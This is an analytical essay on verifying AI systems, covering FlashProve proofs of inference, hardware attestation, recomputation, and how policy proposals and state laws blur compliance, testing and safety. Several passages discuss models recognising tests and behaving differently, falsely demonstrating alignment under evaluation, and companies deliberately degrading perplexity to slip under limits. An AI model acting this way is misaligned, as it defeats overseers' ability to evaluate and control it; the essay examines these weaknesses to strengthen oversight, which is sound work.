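The standard is probably looser mainly because the proof concerns a slightly different model from the one companies normally serve. AI chips round their results at every step, so the final result can depend on the order of the steps. For example, when rounding to three significant figures, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A proof needs one right answer, so FlashProve replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. Anthropic made this version from someone else's compressed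 copy of Maverick, which uses 4 bits for each weight.

On two sets of Wikipedia text, the integer version's first choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If the two differed independently at 6.8% of positions in ordinary replies, only about one 100-token reply in 1,100 would match throughout. Under a strict standard, an honest provider that served the 16-bit model would fail nearly every check. It could serve the integer version instead, but customers would then get a different model.

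Two gaps concern decoding, the way a system turns the model's rankings into text. Chatbots usually choose at random among the likely tokens, but FlashProve doesn't check that the choice was random, so a provider could steer a reply by picking whichever acceptable token it preferred. FlashProve also accepts a truncated reply as complete, so "Yes, if you turn off the power first" could reach the user as a verified "Yes". Sable checks both the random choices and the stopping point.

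### A Lean proof of the protocol

Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin reports that the team proved FlashProve's main security guarantees in Lean because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. This is formal verification in the sense used for seL4. The theorems cover completeness (an honest provider can always produce an acceptable proof), soundness and zero knowledge.

The release includes two programs for checking proofs. One is written in Lean and runs slowly, but a theorem guarantees that it accepts only the statements covered by the soundness proof. The other is a fast C++ program for everyday use, which agreed with the Lean program on every test proof. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the team warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are three versions of the system, and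 does not promise that they match. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them by hand, which is an example of Cohn's gap between a description and a device, where the device is software.

The program that produces the proofs is not formally verified. This matters little for soundness, because a faulty prover can't make a false claim pass a correct checker. It matters more for zero knowledge. If the prover's random numbers were predictable, its proofs could leak the weights even though every one of them was valid.

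### Using the proofs to enforce a rule

Regulators could use FlashProve to check that a company serves only approved models. Under Cankaya's example rules for an international agreement, developers would give at least one independent body a cryptographic commitment to every saved version of a model, and would need approval before using a model, even internally. An inspector could then pick replies and ask for proofs that they came from a model matching an approved commitment.

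Proving every reply would be far too expensive. If a proof takes 72 times as much computing as the reply itself, a company with 1,000 chips serving customers would need 72,000 more. But if inspectors choose one reply in 1,000 after the company has sent it, the company needs only about 72 more. When a tenth of the replies come from an unapproved model, 22 random checks have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. As with the market scales, the sample must be unpredictable. A failure to produce a proof must also count against the company, which is a problem while an honest provider can fail because of rounding.

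The proofs cover only the replies that inspectors know about. A proof that a chatbot ran on approved weights doesn't show what the company's other chips were doing. According to Razzaq, one of Anthropic's intended uses is to confirm that hardware is serving users, and so isn't training new models. To confirm that, inspectors would also have to account for all the work the hardware did, which the schemes for recording data-centre traffic are meant to do.

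### The same weights can behave differently

FlashProve proves that committed weights give a certain output for a certain input. It doesn't prove that the weights are safe or that the output is true. If a model recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, the proof for that answer will still be valid.

An evaluator can still use the proofs to let customers check that they are getting the model she tested. She asks for proofs during the test and records the commitment, and customers later check their own proofs against it. They have to get the commitment from her or from a public register, because a dishonest reseller would supply the one for the cheaper model. Solberg likewise says of Sable that the server must never be the source of the commitment.

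Even then, the customers know only that they are using the weights she tested. The provider may have added hidden instructions to the start of each conversation, and these can greatly change a model's behaviour. Solberg wants users to see the full input for this reason, although companies often treat their instructions as secret. The model may also have new tools, or a filter that was present during the test may be gone. GPT-4's scores on a version of SWE-bench varied tenfold because of such software differences alone.

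The fingerprint is also too strict in one way. Changing one weight in the last decimal place produces a different commitment, even if no user would notice. Rounding the weights to 4 bits does too, so a safety test of Meta's original Maverick would, strictly speaking, be a test of a different model from the one in Anthropic's proofs. Solberg found that the integer versions of two Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Anthropic ran no such tests on its integer Maverick. Such tests would not settle whether the two versions refuse the same dangerous requests, so the evaluator should test the integer version.

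### Secure hardware, recomputation and cheaper proofs

Attestation is the least computationally demanding way to learn what a server is running. It uses signed certificates from the hardware, as some of the treaty proposals do. The user sends an encrypted prompt that only the software in a protected part of the machine can read, and the hardware signs a statement identifying that software. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that an auditor can compare this statement with fingerprints of published source code and keep the certificates in a public log. The model runs at close to its normal speed and needs no integer version.

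But users have to trust the chip maker's secret keys, and the protected part can have flaws like the ones Intel reported. Attestation also depends on somebody having read the code. Miller describes a recent campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to find out which AI providers leaked them. A large reseller then disconnected three providers, one of which apparently runs only on protected hardware. That provider's customers were worse off than the word "attested" might have led them to expect, although the protection itself may have worked, since a prompt can also leak outside the protected hardware. Three providers is also a tiny sample.

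If the weights are public, an auditor can run the model again. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) makes this easier to organise. The provider sends a short fingerprint of the numbers inside the model during the original run, and the auditor recomputes those numbers and compares them with the fingerprint. The comparison tolerates small rounding differences. Song points out that customers of a closed model can't do this, because they have neither the weights nor the hidden parts of the prompt. They would need an auditor whom both they and the provider trust.

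| | FlashProve | Hardware attestation | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is claimed? | The committed weights give this output | This code is running on a genuine protected chip | Running the model again gives nearly the same internal values |
| Of which object? | An integer version of the model, on one short text | One machine and its software | The replies that the auditor picks |
| On what assumptions? | The hash function is secure, the checker is correct, and the user has the right commitment | The chip maker's keys are safe, and somebody has checked the code | The auditor is honest and has the weights and the full prompt |
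| Against what adversary? | A provider that can retry in private | A provider that can't break into the chip | A provider that can't predict the sample |
| With what chance of error? | Tiny and known in advance, if the code matches the theorem | No known figure | Depends on the sample and the tolerance for rounding |
| At what cost? | 72 to 94 times the cost of the reply | Small | About one extra run for each reply checked |

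In Song's own proposal, the company serves its normal model, with the usual rounding, and afterwards proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation were correct to within a published tolerance. By default the system takes 105 samples from each of three kinds of work. If half of the work was wrong, the chance that 105 samples would all miss the errors is 2<sup>−105</sup>, so even a company that made 2<sup>64</sup> attempts to pass would almost certainly fail.

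A provider that cheats on 49% of the work stays just below the threshold, so it is within the rules and may pass every time. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 691 samples of each kind and about 6.6 times as much proving. Song argues that the common ways of cheating, such as switching to a smaller model, make nearly all of the work wrong. That argument is reasonable for a company trying to save money, but less reassuring if the worry is a few altered replies. Song has so far proved full responses only for much smaller models than Maverick, and the argument that the fastest version hides the weights is still incomplete.

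Companies are also selling proofs. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that a start-up called Attestable raised $20 million in August 2026 for a system that handles texts of up to 16,000 tokens, though its speed figures are preliminary. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) takes a different approach, adding low-overhead checks to methods that let a server process data it can't read. Those methods are slow, so the checks make sense mainly for users who would accept the slowdown for privacy anyway.

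### Proving a benchmark score

In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues proposed proving benchmark results in the same way. A developer commits to a model, runs it on a public set of test questions, and publishes a proof that the committed weights got a certain score. Users can later check that the replies they receive come from the weights that got the published score. The researchers tried this on small models.

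FlashProve is fast enough that proving a large model's answers on some benchmarks now seems practical. Its default setting suits multiple-choice questions, because the answer can be a single letter. For 10,000 questions of up to 1,024 tokens each, generating the proofs would take about a day on one chip. The proofs would fill 188 GB, and checking them would take about two days on one machine with 24 threads. Long programming tasks like those in SWE-bench far exceed the current limit on text length.

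Such a proof would catch a developer that made up its score or tested a better model than the one it sells. It wouldn't reveal leaked questions or a faulty answer key, the problems that made SWE-bench Verified unreliable.

### Proving how a developer trained a model

Training is much harder to prove than a reply, because each step changes the weights that the next step starts from. In 2024 a system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger than that classifier. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions two groups that want to prove more limited facts, such as how much computing power a training run used.

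*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes itself as a proof of training for language models, but the auditor learns only one value, computed by applying a public objective to the committed model on public text. The training data affects the proof only through the finished weights. This helps secrecy, but it means an auditor can't use the proof to find out whether the developer trained on forbidden data.

Even a fast and complete proof of training would cover only the run the developer chose to show, so treaty inspectors would still have to look for undeclared runs.

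## Where AI policy proposals take one kind of verification for another

A valid FlashProve proof shows which weights produced a reply, but people could easily mistake it for proof that the model is safe. AI policy proposals invite similar mistakes, because "verified" can cover a broader claim than the one somebody checked. People may take a proof about one component for a proof about the whole system, or evidence that a company followed a rule for evidence that its model is safe. They may also treat a passed test as evidence of a lasting property of a model, although it only shows how one version behaved on some inputs.

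### "Verifiable claims"

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) recommend ten ways to help AI developers back up what they say about their systems, from outside audits to precise measurement of computing power. They define verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. They explain in two footnotes that this standard is looser than formal verification.

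The definition treats "verifiable" as nearly the same as "falsifiable", though. The claim "Our model has never helped anyone make a weapon" counts as verifiable under it because one transcript could refute the claim, although confirming it would be very hard. People who hear a developer call a claim "verifiable" will probably expect that someone could show it to be true.

Brundage and colleagues list some claims that developers might make. One is "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", which an auditor can check against records over time. Another is that the developer will act "in a way that aligns with society's interests". It is hard to imagine evidence that would clearly refute this second claim, so it probably doesn't meet their own definition of a verifiable claim. They acknowledge that developers' claims are often too vague to assess.

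They also avoid treating a proof about a component as a proof about the system. In an appendix on formal verification, they report that proofs of a network's robustness near particular inputs are not enough to justify claims that a system is dependable or secure, but that formal methods can still be useful for the ordinary software around a network. Researchers who analysed YOLO, a popular program for recognising objects in images, found errors that could make it load incorrect but plausible weights. A theorem about the intended weights wouldn't apply to a network running the wrong ones.

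According to another footnote, being able to verify developers' claims would not be enough to ensure responsible development, partly because some important claims can't be verified.

### "Provably physically impossible"

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof is the only sure way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They want powerful hardware to run only "provably compliant systems", which provably meet formal specifications. Such a system can be hardware, software, "social or any combination thereof".

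The seL4 team achieved this kind of verification for software. But Tegmark and Omohundro also write that secure hardware would make it "provably physically impossible for the system to violate the contract" that governs it. Proving this would require a theorem about a physical object, and Cohn had explained in 1989 that no such theorem is possible. Tegmark and Omohundro's evidence is mostly about progress in automated theorem proving, so it supports only the claim that a violation is impossible in a mathematical model of the hardware.

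One of their examples is a lock that opens if and only if somebody uses a correct key. They also report that, for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof about such a lock would still have been valid with that code.

Tegmark and Omohundro also use "prove" in two senses. They write that before a company can sell a new drug, it has to "prove" to experts at an agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration that the drug meets safety standards, and that AI developers should have to do the same. Drug companies do this with clinical trials, which give statistical evidence from a sample of patients, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro want AI developers to supply mathematical proofs that hardware can check automatically. The comparison makes their requirement sound familiar, but nobody has ever proved mathematically that a drug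 is safe. Their plan would need such proofs, because they want molecule-designing AI systems to refuse any design that is not "provably safe for humans".

Their argument that only proof is enough relies on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel: a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that the axioms allow. They infer that if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may well find. This is right in principle for the internal states of a finite computer, since somebody could check them all.

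In the physical world, the lack of a safety proof doesn't mean that an attacker can exploit the system. Suppose the axioms about a street don't limit how fast people can run. Nobody can then prove that a car will stop in time, because the axioms allow a pedestrian to arrive at 300 metres a second, but no real pedestrian can run that fast. A valid proof also covers only the situations that its axioms allow, so an attacker can look for one that they leave out, such as a magnet under the pan of a kitchen scale.

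*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that the relevance of a proof that an AI system is safe might disappear "when physics next gets revised". A faulty sensor or a bribed guard seems more likely than new physics, and either would undermine the proof in the same way, by making its assumptions about the world false.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge much of this at the end of their paper. Their list of unsolved problems includes limiting the errors that arise when people model a physical system as a computation, and proving that a device would detect every physically possible attack. They also distinguish proof from testing, writing that passing evaluations is necessary but not sufficient for safety. They correctly forecast that AI would soon be good at proving theorems, but the guarantee in the paper's opening pages depends on solving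 the listed problems, which are harder than proving theorems. Both later helped write the proposal for Guaranteed Safe AI, which makes the model of the world an explicit part of what a proof claims.

### From a company's actions to a model's tendencies

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) begins by defining verification in the compliance sense, as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". The next sentence extends this to claims about AI, including those about "evaluation results assessing a system's capabilities and propensities".

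Verifying a company's actions requires different evidence from verifying a model's propensities. An inspector can attest that a company ran a test for deception and that the model passed. To conclude that the model has no tendency to deceive, the inspector would also have to know that the test measures deception and that the model behaves the same way outside it. Read literally, the board's wording is careful, because people would attest to the results. But the board later suggests that verification could provide a basis for "steps to verify AI capacities" and make AI's "capacities and tendencies" more transparent. A reader could then easily mistake a passed test for a lasting property of the model.

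The board also gives readers the information they need to avoid this mistake. It writes that current methods can't reliably verify the inner workings of frontier systems to other parties, and that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify directly. The things it lists as verifiable now or soon all concern hardware or conduct: the amount, location and use of computing hardware, the origin of training data, and whether developers follow their testing and safety protocols.

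*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites the board's brief but makes the distinction less clear. It defines verification as one party's ability "to confirm or validate the actions or claims of another". The board's general definition mentions only actions. The board then adds claims about AI, but its examples are fairly specific, such as the size of a company's computing resources. Under the ITU's definition, verifying a company's claim that its model is safe could mean confirming that the model is safe. The definition also includes "validate", although engineers distinguish validation from verification. Yet just before the definition, the ITU warns that models can falsely demonstrate alignment under testing conditions, so an inspector could correctly confirm that a company obtained a test result even if that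 result was misleading.

### The state laws on independent verification organizations

In 2026 three American states passed measures on "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which would assess AI systems from outside the companies that make them. The three measures use this name for different jobs.

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises it as defining independent verification organisations (IVOs) by their "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system". That definition describes evaluators and promises only an assessment of risk. To verify a system in the engineers' sense, IVOs would need a standard to compare it with, and California has not yet decided what that should be. The law tells a state agency to convene working groups to help identify standards, and the agency has until 1 January 2028 to carry out its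 duties.

An early version of the bill went further. Private bodies would have certified the safety of AI models and applications. If somebody sued a developer over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption, which would have made a certificate about a product evidence about a company's conduct. It would also have applied only when somebody claimed that a certified model had done harm, which is when the certificate is most in doubt.

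Virginia has so far ordered only a study of independent verification organisations (IVOs). The original bill would have set up licences for them, according to VPAP (2026), a nonprofit that tracks Virginia politics. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), a commission must instead examine whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible. The IVOs would assess "adherence to standards reflecting best practices" for preventing injury and damage.

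Checking adherence to best practices is compliance verification. It can establish that a developer did what other careful developers do, but not that the best current practices are good enough. Reading "adheres to best practices" as "safe" therefore confuses compliance with safety. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes IVOs, makes this mistake easier by writing in its press release on the Virginia law that IVOs "verify whether AI systems meet safety standards". The legislators were more careful and asked the commission to consider whether anyone has measurable ways to determine levels of risk. People need to know this before they promise to verify those levels.

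Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot. According to Fathom, the state sets "outcome-based safety goals", and the IVOs write technical criteria and assess products against them. A product that passes earns a "trusted seal of approval" and evidence its maker can use in court. Tech Jack Solutions, a minor technology site, reports that the state may approve up to five organisations. It calls the scheme a "pre-market checkpoint", which makes it sound compulsory.

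Suppose one of the goals is that a tutoring app never encourages self-harm, and the criterion is 1,000 simulated conversations without a failure. Passing would suggest a failure rate below 0.3% in similar conversations. Parents who see the seal will probably assume the app meets the goal. If the company switches to a new model the following month, the seal will be based on tests of a version that is no longer on sale. The state could avoid much of this by putting a version number and an expiry date on the seal.

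Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* distinguishes some of these claims well. It calls for "Real evaluation, not a transparency audit", because checking that developers do what they say is different from examining their models. It also warns against mistaking a component for the whole system, comparing tests of a model without the tools and software around it to crash-testing "the engine, not the car".

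But Fathom then says the purpose of these examinations is "to verify that a system does not pose a threat of catastrophic harm". This treats a test result as a lasting property of the system. A crash test works because engineers can reproduce the crashes they worry about, and a car hits a laboratory wall much as it would hit any other. Nobody can stage a representative sample of catastrophes, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesels did in emissions testing.

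Fathom also describes a draft federal bill from June 2026 that distinguishes two of these meanings. Licensed IVOs would alert attorneys general if a system fell out of compliance and also if it posed an imminent threat, so a system that complied with every rule could still trigger an alert.

### A limit measured by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. This might make a promise to slow down easier to check. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training.

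A model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it gives probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*N*</sub> to the tokens that actually come next, its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Better models have lower perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a probability of a quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

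Pachocki suggested common limits that developers would not cross until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". Applying such a limit requires verifying that no company has crossed it, evaluating whether monitoring has reached the milestone, and validating the limit itself by showing that models on the permitted side are less dangerous. Pachocki's evidence, a graph of OpenAI's own models, supports the idea that perplexity tracks progress in pretraining.

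On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In it, the company described perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This description makes it easy to assume that a company that stays within a perplexity limit also limits its model's abilities.

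OpenAI's own models show that pretraining loss may not track capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which training rewards a model for good answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference on the graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If OpenAI had promised in 2023 to build nothing more than slightly better than GPT-4 on this measure, it could have kept the promise and still released GPT-5.2.

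Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures too and called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and stressed that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Under a limit on loss, companies would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

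Kaplan's distinction between a research tool and a limit is important because a company near a limit has a reason to make its model look worse, while OpenAI's researchers have no reason to mislead themselves about their own models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that gives the letter Z zero probability could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z.

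A company could also do this more subtly by training its model to give a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup> to words that make up 1% of the text. The model's perplexity would roughly double, though it might be just as good at most tasks. Larsen and colleagues would want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

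Even honest companies could get figures that aren't comparable, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 400. If one company divides the passage into 250 tokens, its model's average loss per token is 1.6 and its perplexity is about 5. If the other divides it into 200 tokens, its model's average loss is 2 and its perplexity is about 7.4. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily create a shared dataset for testing every company's models, and it could also measure loss per letter.

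According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki acknowledged that companies are hard to compare, that progress also happens outside pretraining, and that perplexity is not directly connected to evaluations people can act on. His essay therefore separates measuring text prediction from judging danger, a distinction that the term "model IQ" blurs.

News coverage can further blur the different kinds of verification. Constantin reports that OpenAI would require companies to show that enough safeguards are in place before they pass a threshold, but her opening summary calls this "proof of safeguards". She also notes that OpenAI did not propose a first limit, anyone to check it, or a penalty for breaking it. Without someone to check, the proposal doesn't yet provide the "verifiability" that Amodei had asked for in September.

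Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as one part of a slowdown, as long as a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply. They think the limit would delay progress even though companies could get round it, and that people could improve the standard over time. That seems right, and the argument doesn't depend on treating a model within the limit as safe. They find it plausible that further training could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

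### One rule and its four claims

Many proposals combine a limit on computing power with a safety test. A simple version is "No model above a compute limit is deployed unless it passes test T." If a government announces that it has verified compliance, the public will want to infer that the deployed models are low-risk, but that inference depends on four claims.

| Claim | How people could check it | How the check could mislead them |
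|---|---|---|
| The developer reported its compute truthfully | Compliance verification: chip counts, cloud companies' records, power meters, re-running parts of the training | The developer has an undeclared data centre, or rented one abroad |
| The test was run properly | Compliance verification: an outside evaluator, or secure hardware running code that both sides have read | The developer saw the questions in advance, or broke into the hardware |
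| The tested model is the deployed one | Cryptographic proof or hardware attestation | The weights are the same, but the instructions, tools or filters have changed |
| Passing T means low risk | Evaluation and validation: research on the test, attempts to bring out hidden abilities, comparison with real incidents | T leaves out the danger, or the model recognises T |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes methods for the first two claims. Developers could notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies would check the notification before providing the computing power. For the test, the board suggests confidential computing, which could keep both the model and the evaluator's questions secret while letting both sides read the program that runs the test.

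Of these claims, cryptographers can best support the one about the deployed model, using proofs of model identity like FlashProve's. But none of these methods helps show that passing T means low risk. If the hardware is secure and the proof is valid, we can be nearly certain that this exact model passed this exact test. Whether the test measures the danger is a question of validation, which no inspector can answer by examining the company more closely.

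Suppose we are 95% confident in the claim about compute, 90% in the conduct of the test, 98% in the identity of the model, and 70% in the claim that passing T means low risk. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.70 ≈ 0.59.

If the four claims aren't independent, the chance that all of them are true could be anywhere between 53% and 70%. The upper limit is 70% because that is the chance that the least certain claim is true. Making the first three claims certain would raise the figure from 59% to 70%, while leaving them alone and raising confidence in T to 90% would raise it to 75%. A government with money for only one improvement should spend it on the test, assuming that the improvements cost about the same.

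The 70% ceiling applies to the argument that a model is harmless. The model itself can be harmless even if T is worthless, but then the test has given us no reason to think so. The rule is more useful when a model fails, because the government can then stop its deployment without knowing exactly how much a pass would have meant.

Even if all four claims were certain, they would not cover models just below the limit or larger ones that a developer uses only internally.

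### In defence of the broad word

Some people will think this section expects too much precision from one word. Engineers, diplomats and lawyers need a common term for checking a company's claims instead of simply believing them, and "verification" is already familiar. The ITU points out that verification has been central to arms control and climate agreements, and expects it to help turn voluntary AI principles into "credible, coordinated action". A narrower term might also have excluded useful methods. Brundage and colleagues could recommend both secure chips and rewards for people who find flaws because their definition covers any good evidence.

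Specialists also usually know which meaning they need. The UN board's expert roundtable included Baker, Harack, Scher and Trager, who have all written about checking AI agreements, and Dalrymple and Ammann reviewed the brief. All of them are unlikely to confuse counting chips with proving a theorem. This is a good defence of technical papers that define their terms and whose readers check the definitions, but a weak one for seals, press releases and laws, whose readers include parents and juries. For example, VIPER's designers knew what Cohn had and had not proved, but its customers had only the advertisements to go on.

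The best argument for using "verification" broadly is that imperfect checks can add up. Brundage and colleagues expect that it will take many mechanisms to support a broad claim about a complicated system. They drew inspiration from assurance cases, which include safety cases. Writing out such a case makes it easier to spot when one kind of verification has been taken for another, because anyone who infers "the model is safe" from "the company kept to the limit" has to supply the missing step.

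Several checks give more assurance than one when they test the same claim and tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test catches half of all dangerous models and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 18%. If it also passes a second, independent test of the same quality, the chance falls to about 10%, and passing a third lowers it to about 5%. But if dangerous models pass the first test because they recognise that they are being tested, they will probably pass the others too, and the chance stays near 18%.

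Checks on different claims don't add up in this way. Five independent methods of counting chips can make us very sure of the chip count, but they don't make us any more confident in test T. The argument about layers therefore holds when a government runs several different tests for the same danger, or uses cameras, sales records and whistleblowers to look for the same hidden data centre, but not when it offers a long list of checks on a company's conduct as evidence about what the company's model will do.
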